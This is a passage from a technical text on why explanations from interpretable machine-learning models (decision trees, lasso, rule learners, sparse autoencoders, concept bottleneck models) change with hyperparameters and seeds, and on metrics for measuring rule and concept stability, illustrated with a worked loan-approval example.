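The first tree classifies 75 applicants correctly and the second 74, yet they have no rule in common. The new root changes which applicants reach each later test. In the first tree, the root removes the eight bankrupt applicants, all of whom had a steady income and failed to repay. Among the remaining 92, income predicts repayment much better than before. Its gain rises to 0.106, ahead of 0.077 for missed payments, so the tree never tests for missed payments. The second tree uses income only for applicants who have missed a payment, and it never tests for bankruptcy.

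Unlike the two loan models in the earlier example, these trees make different decisions about 19 of the 100 applicants. The first correctly refuses the eight bankrupt applicants, whom the second approves. The first also refuses the 11 people with neither a steady income nor a missed payment, whom the second approves, and nine of them repaid. Among those 19, the first tree is right about ten and the second about nine, so their overall accuracy differs by only one percentage point.

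The tree switches when the minimum rises from 8 to 9, so a sweep from 5 to 8 or from 9 to 20 would not show the switch. A small change in the data could also cause it. If one of the eight bankrupt applicants had repaid, the gain from bankruptcy would fall to 0.069 and the gain from missed payments to 0.107, and missed payments would be at the root even with a minimum of 5.

A learner that searches over whole trees doesn't fix the root too early. But it still has to return one tree, and if two trees are nearly tied, a small change in a hyperparameter can change which one it returns.

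### Input variables that can replace one another

Income and savings always go together in the lender's original data, so a linear model's predictions for past applicants depend only on the sum of their two coefficients. Suppose a sum of 0.6 fits best. The lasso penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, which add up to 0.6 whether income has all the weight or the two variables share it equally. Neither the data nor the penalty determines the split, so it depends on the software, which may, for example, favour whichever column comes first. Ridge regression always splits the weight equally because it penalises squares, which add up to 0.36 if one variable has all the weight and 0.18 if each has 0.3.

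The *elastic net* combines the lasso and ridge penalties, and a hyperparameter sets the mix. Moving the mix slightly away from pure lasso can change the explanation from "income" to "income and savings equally", with almost no change in the predictions.

Each test in a decision tree uses one variable. If income and savings carry the same information, testing savings after income adds nothing, so savings do not appear in the branches below. If the two are only very similar, a small difference in gain decides which one the tree uses. A linear model can shift weight gradually from one variable to the other, but a tree has to replace a whole test.

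### Losses with several local optima

The loss of a ridge or regularised logistic regression is convex and has a single lowest point, which any sound training method will find. Rule learners and neural networks usually have no such guarantee and can end at a *local optimum*, where every small change makes the model worse even though an equally good or better model exists elsewhere.

For example, suppose the lender allows only one rule for the original loan data, and the learner improves that rule by adding or removing one condition at a time. The rules "owns home" and "steady income and no missed payment" are each right about 74 of the 100 applicants. Every such change to the home rule lowers its accuracy, and the least harmful, adding "no missed payment", leaves it right about only 66. A learner that starts near the home rule will therefore stay there, and one that starts near the income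 rule won't find the home rule.

Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data from different random starting weights, and the runs ended in 32 distinct minima with about equal test error. Sparse autoencoders and concept-based models with learned rulebooks, such as the Concept-based Memory Reasoner of Debot and colleagues, are also neural networks, so the random seed can affect what they learn. Some hyperparameters, such as the weight of a penalty, change the loss and so create or remove optima. Others, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, only affect which optimum training reaches.

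However, randomness in training does not always lead to several explanations. Bensmail trained boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it, on the tumour data described earlier, changing only the seed between runs. The resulting explanations clustered around a single one. The explanations from most neural networks trained on the same data also agreed, but those from a minority pointed in the opposite direction.

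### Size limits that make cases share a rule

A limit on a model's size forces it to treat different groups alike. With one rule, the lender must leave out either the home owners without a steady income or the people with a steady income, a clean record and no home. With two, it can cover both groups, and accuracy rises from 74 to 90. With four, accuracy is still 90, but the learner has used the extra rules to divide up people whom two rules already handled correctly. Many different divisions give the same accuracy.

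A minimum leaf size has much the same effect. In the second tree above, the eight bankrupt applicants have to share a rule with 23 other people who missed a payment and had a steady income. Most of those 23 repaid, so the lender approves the whole group. An explanation that cites the steady income is true of the tree, but it leaves out that the bankrupt applicants were approved because the minimum leaf size prevented the tree from giving them their own rule.

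### Whether more data would settle the rules

More data would remove some of these causes. With 10,000 applicants in the same proportions, the bankrupt group would have 800 members, and a minimum leaf size of 10 would no longer exclude it. A larger sample would also give a more precise estimate of the gap between 0.120 and 0.118. *Can we Agree?* (2023) found that larger samples made the explanations of different high-performing models agree more, although better performance did not always come with more agreement.

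Income and savings would still coincide in a sample of any size drawn from the same population. More data may not remove differences between kinds of model either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made identical predictions and found that their explanations attributed those predictions to different input variables in more than a third of cases. Tree-based and linear models differed systematically on every dataset, with several seeds and with both SHAP and LIME. The paper argues from a theoretical result that neither more data nor better tuning would remove this disagreement. However, switching between a tree and a linear model is a bigger change than adjusting leaf size, and the study compares estimates of importance, not written rules. It therefore doesn't show how much the rules would vary within one kind of model.

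### EvoXplain

Bensmail developed a method, EvoXplain, to test whether equally accurate models of one kind share an explanation. A February 2026 version of the work applied it to two standard datasets. Breast Cancer contains measurements of tumour cells, such as radius and concavity, along with the diagnosis. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. On each dataset, Bensmail repeatedly trained logistic regressions, which differed in regularisation strength, and random forests, which combine many decision trees grown on random samples of the data.

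SHAP explained each trained model with a vector containing one number per input variable. EvoXplain compares only the direction of these vectors, not their length, so two explanations match if the variables have the same signs and relative weights. It then groups the vectors with k-means, which finds k group centres and assigns each vector to the nearest. To choose k, it uses the silhouette score, which is high when vectors are much closer to their own group than to the next nearest. If no grouping scores above a threshold, EvoXplain reports one group. This could mean that the explanations all agree or that they are scattered without any pattern, so a later version adds a measure of agreement to distinguish the two cases.

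Both kinds of model produced several groups of explanations on both datasets, while their accuracy stayed similar. The groups were fairly even in size on Breast Cancer and more uneven on COMPAS. For the random forests on Breast Cancer, the average of all the explanations fell outside the dense groups, so it did not describe any model that had been trained. This happened even when every forest came from the same split of the data.

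The February version also makes the stronger claim that several distinct explanations exist at almost the same hyperparameter value. Bensmail concluded this, and took gradual drift to be ruled out, because some groups of logistic regressions had nearly identical average regularisation strengths.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with how logistic regression works. For given data and regularization strength, it has a single solution that changes continuously with the strength, so the same data can't produce two very different explanations at almost the same strength. Groups can still have the same average strength for other reasons. For instance, if they include models trained on different splits of the data, each group could span the whole range of strengths, and the data would separate them. An experiment on synthetic data in the same version fits this reading. The explanations formed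 a single group when the strength was fixed, and several groups returned only when it varied.

The later version, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, applies EvoXplain to the tumour data and now describes the explanations of logistic regressions as "a graded trajectory with distinguishable ends" rather than as discrete groups. In 98 of the 100 splits, a single threshold in the strength separated the two groups that k-means found. Bensmail points out that k-means would cut any such ordered path in two at one point, so the cut doesn't show that the groups are discrete. The number of groups also depended on the explanation tool, with two in every split for LIME and two to six for SHAP.

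The regularisation strengths in this experiment span six powers of ten. With LIME, most of the change in the explanations occurred over three of them and was largely over by C = 1, where C is the inverse of the regularisation strength. C = 1 is also the default in scikit-learn, a widely used software library. The library's standard grid for automatic searches includes values on both sides of this transition, so the search for the best accuracy also determines which genes the explanation ranks first.

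The two versions use different data, so the later one does not directly test the Breast Cancer and COMPAS results. But the argument about a single, continuous solution applies to any dataset. For logistic regression, the claim that separate explanations coexist at one regularization strength is best set aside, but the finding that explanations change substantially between strengths at similar accuracy remains. The argument does not cover the random forests, which draw random samples and can differ even when every setting is the same.

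### Smooth sensitivity and non-identifiability

Bensmail's two versions describe different kinds of instability. Under *smooth sensitivity*, each setting gives one answer, which changes gradually as the setting changes, as in regularised logistic regression on fixed data. Under *non-identifiability*, the same data and setting allow several answers, as with the lasso when income and savings always coincide. Local optima have a similar effect in practice, because training can produce different models from the same setting.

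The tree with the forbidden root gives one answer at each minimum leaf size, but that answer changes when the minimum goes from 8 to 9. Researchers testing for non-identifiability therefore have to look for different answers at a single setting, since a change between settings is not evidence of it.

Retraining with other seeds will reveal many ties, but not one that the software always breaks by column order. Swapping the order of the income and savings columns would reveal a tie of this kind between the two.

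In a model with random training, a hyperparameter can change how likely each answer is. Suppose that with four rules allowed, 70% of seeds produce a rulebook that relies on income and 30% one that relies on savings, and that with five rules the shares are 40% and 60%. A developer who trains one model at each setting will get different answers with a probability of

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

Two models trained with four rules would differ with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and two trained with five rules would differ with a probability of 0.48. Most of the apparent effect of changing the number of rules would therefore appear even if that number stayed the same. Changing it does have an effect, because it shifts the share of models that learn each explanation.

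In Bensmail's logistic regressions, only the regularisation strength varied within each split, but the strength at which the explanation changed depended on the data. C = 0.1 was on the strongly regularised side of that point in 26 of the 100 splits and on the weakly regularised side in the other 74. A lender whose model has smooth sensitivity can keep its explanation by fixing the setting and the data, but new data could change the explanation. If the explanation is non-identifiable, fixing the setting only hides the alternatives.

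## How to measure whether rules and concepts have stayed the same

Measuring structural stability requires a test for whether two rules or concepts are the same and a formula that turns the matches into a score. Either choice can change the result. The two-rule and four-rule loan models score anywhere from below 0 to 1, depending on what is compared.

### Shared rules and the problem of size

Let A and B be two rulebooks. The Jaccard index is the number of rules they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The *Dice-Sørensen index*, or Dice for short, divides twice the number of shared rules by the summed sizes of the two books:

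J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Jaccard and Dice indices are both 1 for identical rulebooks and 0 for rulebooks with nothing in common. Two rulebooks with ten rules each, six of them shared, have a Jaccard index of 6/14 = 0.43 and a Dice index of 12/20 = 0.60. Since D = 2J/(1 + J), the two indices rank pairs of rulebooks in the same order, but a Jaccard score from one study can't be compared directly with a Dice score from another.

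With more than two models, researchers usually average the similarity over all pairs. *MOSS* (Liu and Mazumder, 2025) does this with Dice scores for rule sets trained on different samples of the data. An average can hide how few rules all the models share. If three models have the rules {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, each pair scores 0.5, yet no rule appears in all three. *MOSS* therefore also shows which rules appear in every model. When Liu and Mazumder trained RuleFit, a rule learner built for accuracy, on five splits of a galaxy dataset, it learned nine rules each time, none of which appeared in all five models.

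Both indices can understate stability when the hyperparameter under study is the number of rules. Suppose a lender trains one model with 5 rules and another with 15, and the larger set contains all 5 rules from the smaller one. Everything a credit officer learned from the first set still applies, but Dice is only 2 × 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.5 and Jaccard is 0.33. For sets of m and n rules, with m the smaller, Dice can never exceed 2m/(m + n). In a sweep from 5 rules to 20, Dice similarity to the first model would fall to 0.4 even if every new model kept all the earlier rules.

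A containment score removes this effect by dividing the number of shared rules by the size of the smaller book:

C = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Simpson's measure is 1 in the example, and it equals Dice divided by the highest Dice possible for two sets of those sizes. A rule-induction paper in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* pairs it with Braun's measure, which divides the number of shared items by the size of the larger set. The two values form an interval, from 0.33 to 1 in the example, and the paper advises against relying on the similarity when the interval is wide.

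Containment can't replace Dice because it doesn't measure how many rules the larger set adds. If all five rules in one set appear in a set of 100, containment is 1, even though someone who knows the five still has 95 to read. A sweep over size should therefore report both scores and the number of rules in each model.

### Agreement by chance

Researchers often compare which variables two models use, rather than comparing their rules. There are far fewer variables than possible rules, so two models can share many variables by chance. If each model picks k of d variables at random, they share k²/d on average, and their expected Dice index is k/d. With ten variables, the expected index is 0.2 for random models that use two variables each and 0.8 for those that use eight. A hyperparameter that lets models use more variables will therefore seem to make them more stable.

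Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, list five properties that a stability measure should have. It should

- work when models select different numbers of variables
- fall as the selection of each variable becomes more erratic
- have fixed upper and lower bounds
- reach its maximum only when all the selections are identical, and always then
- have a constant expected value when the selection is random.

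They checked 15 published measures and found none with all five. Jaccard and Dice fail only the last. Nogueira and colleagues then proposed a measure that has them all. For M models and d variables, let p_f be the share of models that use variable f, and k̄ the average number of variables per model. Then

Φ = 1 − [ (1/d) Σ_f s_f² ] / [ (k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d) ], where s_f² = M/(M − 1) · p_f(1 − p_f)

The term s_f² is the variance in whether models use variable f. It is 0 if all or none of the models use f, and largest if half do. The denominator is the average variance expected if each model picked its variables at random. Φ is therefore 1 for identical selections and about 0 for random ones.

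The two loan models show how much the correction can matter. They share two of their three variables and differ only in whether they use income or savings, so Dice is 0.67. This is the lowest Dice possible here, because any two sets of three variables chosen from four share at least two. Random choices would share 2.25 on average, so the models overlap less than expected by chance and Φ is negative. With k̄ = 3 and a variance of 0.5 for both income and savings, Φ = 1 − 0.25/0.1875 = −0.33.

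Φ equals Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for how far several raters agree, when each model is treated as a rater that marks every variable as "in" or "out". Nogueira and colleagues therefore borrow a benchmark from research on rater agreement, which classes values above 0.75 as excellent agreement and values below 0.40 as poor. The equivalence also provides confidence intervals, which the pairwise averages lacked. In simulations with 100 models, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time.

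Chance overlap matters less for whole rules. In a rulebook like that of Debot and colleagues, each concept has one of three roles in a rule, so the four loan concepts allow 3⁴ = 81 conditions. Two random rulebooks of four rules each would have an expected Dice index of about 0.05, and with 112 concepts it would be practically zero. But real learners tend to select rules that cover many cases, so two models can share a rule because it is one of the few that any learner would find.

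Similar variables also make stability harder to measure. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several measures that account for similarity between variables, so that replacing a variable with a similar one lowers the stability score less than replacing it with an unrelated one. Its experiment covers all 16,384 ways of choosing two sets from seven variables, and the adjusted measures differ strongly from the unadjusted one. An adjusted measure suits a geneticist who regards two genes as markers of the same process. It would be a poor choice for the lender, because treating income and savings as nearly equivalent hides the change that matters to an applicant.

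### When two rules count as the same

Suppose one tree tests for income above 30,000 and another for income above 30,500. An exact comparison counts these tests as different, though few applicants earn between the two amounts. Margot and Luta (2021), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, point out that for a continuous variable, trees grown from two independent samples have no chance of cutting at the same value. In a hyperparameter sweep the data stay the same, so exact matches are more common, but they still can't be relied on because a larger minimum leaf size may forbid one cut and move the threshold to the next permitted value.

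Margot and Luta's remedy is to divide the values of each variable into q groups of equal size and replace every threshold with the number of its group before computing Dice. If 30,000 and 30,500 both lie in the fourth tenth of incomes, the two rules match. This binning doesn't change the models themselves, whereas SIRUS bins the variables before training. Whether two rules match now depends on where the boundaries fall. With a boundary at 30,200, the two rules would still differ, while thresholds of 27,000 and 30,100 might match. A small q also makes almost any two thresholds match, so checking several values of q helps show whether the result depends on that choice.

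Another approach ignores the wording and compares the cases that each rule covers. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) defines an overlap rate between two rules of one rule set, which also works for rules from different models:

overlap-rate(r₁, r₂) = |cover(r₁) ∩ cover(r₂)| / |cover(r₁)|

Here cover(r) is the set of cases that satisfy the rule's condition. If 400 applicants earn more than 30,000 and 390 of them earn more than 30,500, the rate is 390/400 = 0.975 as a share of the first group and 390/390 = 1 as a share of the second. The direction matters more when the rules differ more in breadth. The two-rule loan model approves 40 past applicants because they have a steady income and no missed payment. The first rule of the four-rule model covers 20 of those 40 and nobody else, so the rates are 0.5 and 1.

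Margot and Luta suggest relaxing their score by comparing the cases that rules cover, since two rules can be worded differently but have the same effect if a table contains the same variable twice. This is sound for true duplicates, such as income in euros and income in dollars. But "steady income" and "savings" also cover exactly the same people in the lender's data, so this method would treat them as one concept, even though an applicant can lose a job and keep their savings.

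*GuideR* (2018), which presents a rule learner that users can steer, compares how two rule sets treat pairs of cases instead of matching rules one by one. The rule sets agree on a pair if they treat it alike, for instance if each covers both cases with a common rule. The score is the probability that they agree on a random pair. The lender's 100 applicants form 4,950 pairs. The two-rule model covers 900 pairs with a common rule that the four-rule model splits between different rules, and the models agree on the other 4,050, for a score of 0.82. Most of that agreement is uninformative, however, because 3,580 of the pairs share no rule in either model. Among the 1,370 pairs that share a rule in at least one model, the two agree on only 470, or 34%.

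*Logical equivalence* is the strictest comparison that disregards wording. Two rulebooks are equivalent if they give the same prediction for every possible combination of true and false concepts. A single rule that joins concepts with "and" can be reworded only by reordering the concepts, so equivalence matters mainly for whole rulebooks, such as the two-rule loan model and its three-rule rewrite. Before comparing rule lists, one has to add to each rule the condition that no earlier rule applied.

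The number of combinations doubles with each added concept. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) avoid the same growth when checking whether a set of concepts is enough to guarantee a prediction. They assume that restoring a concept never turns the model away from its original prediction, so each check takes only one run of the model. Such an assumption doesn't hold for rulebooks that can require a concept to be false. For these, a logical constraint solver can search for a combination on which two rulebooks give different results. It often succeeds without listing every combination, but the worst case is still exponential.

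Random sampling takes less computation. If two rulebooks agree on 10,000 random combinations, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.03% of all combinations. But a rule that names 20 concepts holds for only about one random combination in a million, so a sample of this size would almost certainly miss a difference in such a rule.

The measures give very different results for the two-rule and four-rule loan models.

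| What one compares | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules, exact match (Dice) | 0 |
| Variables used (Dice) | 0.67 |
| Variables used, corrected for chance (Φ) | −0.33 |
| Pairs of past applicants that share a rule | 0.82 |
| Predictions for all 16 combinations of concepts | 0.75 |
| Predictions for the 100 past applicants | 1 |

A published stability of 0.82 and one of 0 could thus come from the same two models. Nogueira and colleagues repeat a warning that researchers who can choose among many measures may, perhaps unintentionally, pick the one that makes their algorithm look best. Fixing the measure before the sweep prevents this. If people will read the rules, an exact match after binning is the natural choice, with agreement in predictions reported separately.

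### Concepts without names

In a sparse autoencoder, the learned features have no names and come in no particular order. Feature 12 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 12 in another. Each feature does have a vector, which gives its direction among the activations of the network it describes. Researchers can compare two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

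The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose two small dictionaries have three features each, with the following similarities.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The *nearest-neighbour score* averages the highest similarity in each row, which gives (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.82. It is quick to compute, but it matches both A1 and A2 to B1 and leaves B2 unmatched. The score from B to A is only (0.95 + 0.35 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.63, because B2 has no good counterpart. It is therefore better to compute the score in both directions.

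The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, so no feature counts twice. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for an average of 0.63. However, its running time grows roughly with the cube of the dictionary size, which makes it slow for tens of thousands of features. If a feature has split in two, one-to-one matching also pairs only one half with the original and treats the other as new, whereas the nearest-neighbour score can match both halves to the original.

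Applying a cut-off to these similarities gives the fraction of features that are shared. If features count as the same when their similarity is at least 0.8, the Hungarian matching gives one shared feature out of three, and the nearest-neighbour method from A to B gives two. At a cut-off of 0.5, the Hungarian matching gives two out of three and the nearest-neighbour method gives all three. No cut-off is obviously right, so a curve of the shared fraction at every cut-off is more informative than a single number. If the dictionaries differ in size, the number of matched pairs can replace the number of shared rules in the Dice and containment formulas, but the same problem of size remains.

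In 768 dimensions, two random vectors usually have a similarity within 0.04 of zero. But the best match for a random vector among 10,000 others has a similarity of about 0.14, so that is the chance baseline for a nearest-neighbour score in this case.

Cosine similarity makes sense only for vectors in the same space. It can be used to compare concepts from two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same network, but not concepts from two separately trained networks, because each network may arrange its internal coordinates differently. To compare concepts across networks, a researcher can run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the activations of their concepts.

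### Concepts with names

When people supply the concepts, there is nothing to match, but the model may still represent or use a concept differently after retraining. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, study image networks that were not built around concepts. They train a linear classifier to detect a labelled concept, such as a pedestrian's head, from the network's activations, and take the classifier's weights as the concept's vector. They repeat this N times from different starting conditions and define consistency as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

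consistency = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

The combined score is the vector's consistency across runs multiplied by *separability*, which is how well the classifiers distinguish the concept from other concepts, measured by their average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1). Separability is included because a vector could come out the same in every run and still fail to detect the concept. For example, a consistency of 0.9 and a separability of 0.5 give a combined score of 0.45. The network stays fixed throughout, so the score measures the repeatability of the detector, not of the network.

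In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) knew of no standardised metric for the stability of explanations from concept bottleneck models. They propose the Jaccard index between the concepts active for a clean image and those active for a corrupted version of it. They test 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects. An existing type of concept bottleneck model scored as low as 0.3 on noisy images, and their own model scored about 0.3 higher on average. Since a model with more active concepts would get more overlap by chance, they thresholded the older model so that both had the same average number of active concepts.

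This experiment varies the input, but the same formula would work for hyperparameters if one compared the concepts that two trained models activate for the same clean image. Shared concept names make this comparison easy, but two encoders may both have a concept called "striped" that responds to different images in each. Correlating their activations for each concept across many images would help detect this.

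Uyterlinde and colleagues vary one hyperparameter and measure how often an active concept, such as "school", comes with its more general parent, such as "building". This is not a measure of stability. In their model, each concept occupies a cone in a curved space and is active for an image that falls within a scaled version of its cone. The hyperparameter is a strictness setting that controls the scale. On a dataset of scenes, the share of active concepts that came with their parent dropped from 84% to 17% as the setting went from 1.5 to 1.2.

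Under the model's formula, any concept active at the smaller scale is also active at the larger one, so containment is 1 for any given image. But at the smaller scale, most of the specific concepts no longer appear with the general ones that made them interpretable. A containment score of 1 therefore doesn't ensure that an explanation has kept its structure.

### Two comparisons of rule learners

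Guidotti and Ruggieri made the widest comparison of interpretable models by structural stability. They used ten public datasets, with between 208 and 581,012 cases, and seven algorithms: two for trees, two for rule sets and three for linear models. They split each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine parts at a time, and repeated this five times, which gave 50 models for every combination of algorithm, dataset and pre-processing method. The pre-processing either selected variables, rebalanced the classes by adding or removing cases, or left the data unchanged.

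To compare two models, they marked each variable 1 if a model used it and 0 if it didn't, then computed Pearson's correlation between the two models' lists. This gives −0.33 for the loan models, the same as Φ, because the two measures are always equal when both models use the same number of variables. They averaged the correlation over all pairs of the 50 models. They also counted variables, nodes and rules, but warned that a steady count can mislead, since two models may each use ten variables but share few of them.

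Linear models were the most stable and decision trees the least. On census data, the correlation for linear models was always very close to 1. The ranking by accuracy was roughly the reverse, with trees and rule sets the most accurate and linear models the least. Selecting variables beforehand made models more stable.

Part of the linear models' advantage comes from measuring only which variables a model uses. Ordinary and ridge regression rarely set a coefficient to exactly zero, so nearly every model uses nearly every variable, whatever the data. Comparing how models rank their coefficients is a stricter test. The review *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) notes that the right similarity measure depends on whether an algorithm returns a set, a ranking or something else. Guidotti and Ruggieri compared rankings of coefficients by size, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation.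 The lasso was generally more stable than ridge regression on this measure, which they attributed to the lasso using fewer variables.

The algorithms ran at their default settings, so the ranking describes stability under changes in the data. In the one exception, Guidotti and Ruggieri varied the minimum number of cases that C4.5, a tree learner, needs to split a node, from 2 up to half the dataset. At each value they recorded the mean and standard deviation of the number of nodes across the 50 trees. Larger trees varied more in size, partly because a tree with 1,000 nodes has more room to vary than one with ten. The experiment compares trees only by size and only with others grown at the same minimum, so it doesn't show whether a tree grown with a minimum of 2 shares any tests with one grown with a minimum of 4.

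Margot and Luta combine stability with two other qualities in a single score for interpretability:

I = α₁ · predictivity + α₂ · stability + α₃ · simplicity

Margot and Luta score each algorithm by a weighted average of predictivity, stability and simplicity, giving each a weight of one third. Predictivity is the share of a naive baseline's error that the model removes. Stability is the binned Dice index between two models trained on separate halves of the training data. Simplicity is the lowest total rule length among the competing algorithms, divided by the algorithm's own total.

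SIRUS had the highest combined score on all six regression datasets. On a dataset about computer performance, the components were as follows.

| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| SIRUS | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

SIRUS gets the highest score although it removes less than half of the baseline's error and RuleFit removes nearly all of it. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, RuleFit would lead by 0.63 to 0.53. A weighted sum lets stability make up for poor predictions. Yu and Kumbier's procedure prevents this by discarding inaccurate models first. The simplicity score also depends on which algorithms are compared, so adding one can change the scores of all the others. Margot and Luta name the rule learner RIPPER as the most interpretable on the three classification datasets, but a decision tree has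 a higher score in their results on two of the three.

Margot and Luta's regression trees scored between 0.63 and 1.0 on stability, and exactly 1.0 on three of the six datasets. This seems to conflict with Guidotti and Ruggieri's finding that trees are the least stable. One possible cause is that Margot and Luta allowed at most 20 leaves, while one of Guidotti and Ruggieri's tree learners had no depth limit by default. Wide bins would also raise the scores by hiding differences between thresholds. We therefore can't safely generalise that trees are unstable across tree sizes and measures. Margot and Luta did not tune their algorithms either, so neither study shows how changing a setting affects the rules.

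### Separating the setting from the seed

To tell the effect of a setting from that of the seed, a researcher can train several models per setting, with different seeds and the same data, and compare two kinds of similarity. Let W(a) be the average similarity between models trained at setting a, and B(a, b) the average similarity between a model from setting a and a model from setting b. The gap is

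G(a, b) = ½ [W(a) + W(b)] − B(a, b)

Suppose a lender trains models with five rules and with six, using five seeds for each setting, and measures similarity with the Dice coefficient. There are ten pairs of models within each setting and 25 between the two settings.

| | Within a setting | Between settings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First learner | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Second learner | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

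A sweep with a single seed would show a similarity of about 0.65 for both learners. For the first, models differ by 0.30 when only the seed changes, and changing the number of rules adds 0.05. Fixing the number of rules would therefore barely help, because about 86% of the difference (0.30 out of 0.35) would remain. For the second, the seed accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.35, so most of the difference comes from the number of rules.

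The lender should report W for each setting as well as the average. If W is 0.9 with five rules and 0.5 with fifteen, the setting affects how repeatable the explanation is, but you can't see this from the average of 0.7. Nogueira and colleagues measured stability this way at a series of lasso penalties, using 100 resampled datasets for each. Their confidence intervals and tests can show that one penalty gives more repeatable selections than another. But two penalties can both have a Φ of 1 and select entirely different variables, so W alone doesn't show whether the explanation stays the same when the setting changes.

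A difference in the number of rules can also create a gap by itself. If every five-rule model is identical and every fifteen-rule model contains those five rules plus the same ten others, W is 1 at both settings, B is 0.5, and the gap is 0.5. If we use containment instead of Dice, the gap is 0. Computing the gap with both measures helps separate the loss of old rules from the addition of new ones.

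A permutation test can check whether a small gap could be due to chance, even though the pairs are not independent (each model appears in several of them). The researcher pools the models, repeatedly divides them into two groups at random, and counts how often the gap between the random groups is at least as large as the real one. With three seeds per setting, the six models can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. With five seeds per setting, there are 126 ways, and the p-value can go as low as 0.008.

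For a learner with no randomness, such as a standard decision tree, W is always 1, so any difference between settings is due to the setting. The lender may still want to know whether that difference is large compared with the effect of collecting slightly different data. To check this, the lender can use resampled datasets instead of seeds, as long as both settings use the same samples.

In a longer sweep, comparing only neighbouring settings can miss a gradual change. If each step replaces one rule in ten, neighbours always have a Dice index of 0.9, but after ten steps none of the original rules may remain. A table of B for every pair of settings shows both this drift and any plateaus where the rules hardly change. The research centre DFKI describes a similar use of plateaus in its catalogue of metrics for explanation methods, where a method's setting is adjusted step by step to find the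 region in which its explanations converge. For rulebooks, a setting in the middle of a plateau is easier to defend than one at the edge, provided that accuracy there is acceptable and W is high enough for the plateau to be meaningful.

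## What happens when the number of rules changes

Changing the number of rules a model may learn often barely affects its accuracy. In Debot and colleagues' Concept-based Memory Reasoner, the rulebook could still change completely, because another part of the model can compensate for rules that fit badly.

### How the Concept-based Memory Reasoner makes a prediction

As in the earlier loan example, a concept encoder estimates the applicant's concepts from the application. The model counts a concept as true if the estimate is above 50%. A selector reads the same application and spreads weight over the rules, and the probability of approval is the total weight of the rules that the concepts satisfy. The model has a separate rulebook for each yes/no question it answers, and a hyperparameter sets how many rules each rulebook may contain. The model stores each rule as a list of numbers (an embedding),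 which a third network turns into one role per concept: positive if the concept must be true, negative if it must be false, or irrelevant.

A person can read the rules and check whether they hold, but cannot read why the selector gave a rule its weight.

During training the roles are still uncertain. Let Pᵢ, Nᵢ and Iᵢ be the probabilities that concept i is positive, negative or irrelevant in a rule. They sum to 1, and the probability that the rule holds for an applicant is

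Πᵢ ( Iᵢ + Pᵢ·[cᵢ true] + Nᵢ·[cᵢ false] )

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is correct and 0 otherwise. After training, each concept gets its most likely role, so that every embedding stands for exactly one rule. The rules, the encoder and the selector all learn together, which means that a different number of rules changes the cases each rule has to cover. An earlier model, the Deep Concept Reasoner, generates a new rule for every input and so has no fixed rulebook to compare between settings.

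### Rules that resemble their cases

Suppose the lender trains this model with two rules, on data in which all 60 applicants in the four approved groups repaid and the other 40 applicants did not. The selector sends the 40 approved applicants with a steady income and savings to the first rule. None of them missed a payment. Half own a home, so home ownership has to be irrelevant for the rule to hold for all 40. Each of the other three concepts can either have its matching role or be irrelevant, which gives 2³ = 8 possible rules. They range from "income, savings and no missed payment" to an empty rule, which has no conditions and always holds.

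All eight are right about these applicants. If the second rule requires a home, the selector can use that rule for everyone the lender should refuse, and none of them will meet it. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of the eight, so training runs with different seeds can end with different ones.

Debot and colleagues therefore multiply the likelihood of each positive case by a second product:

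Πᵢ ( 0.5·Iᵢ + Pᵢ·[cᵢ true] + Nᵢ·[cᵢ false] )

The second product differs from the first only in that an irrelevant concept counts half. For the 40 applicants, the rule with three conditions scores 0.5 and the empty rule scores 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so training favours the rule that includes every condition its cases share. The second product would not be enough by itself, because if a concept is true for one case and false for another, the product over both cases is 0.25 whenever Pᵢ and Nᵢ are equal, even if each is 0.5. The first product breaks this tie, because the rule is certain to hold for both cases only if the concept is irrelevant.

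This determines the roles once we know which cases share a rule, but the grouping of cases depends on the number of rules. In the loan example, the following rulebooks score best.

| Rules allowed | Conditions for approval |
|---|---|
| Two | income, savings, no missed payment |
| | no income, no savings, owns home |
| Three | income, savings, owns home, no missed payment |
| | income, savings, no home, no missed payment |
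| | no income, no savings, owns home |
| Four | income, savings, owns home, no missed payment |
| | income, savings, no home, no missed payment |
| | no income, no savings, owns home, no missed payment |
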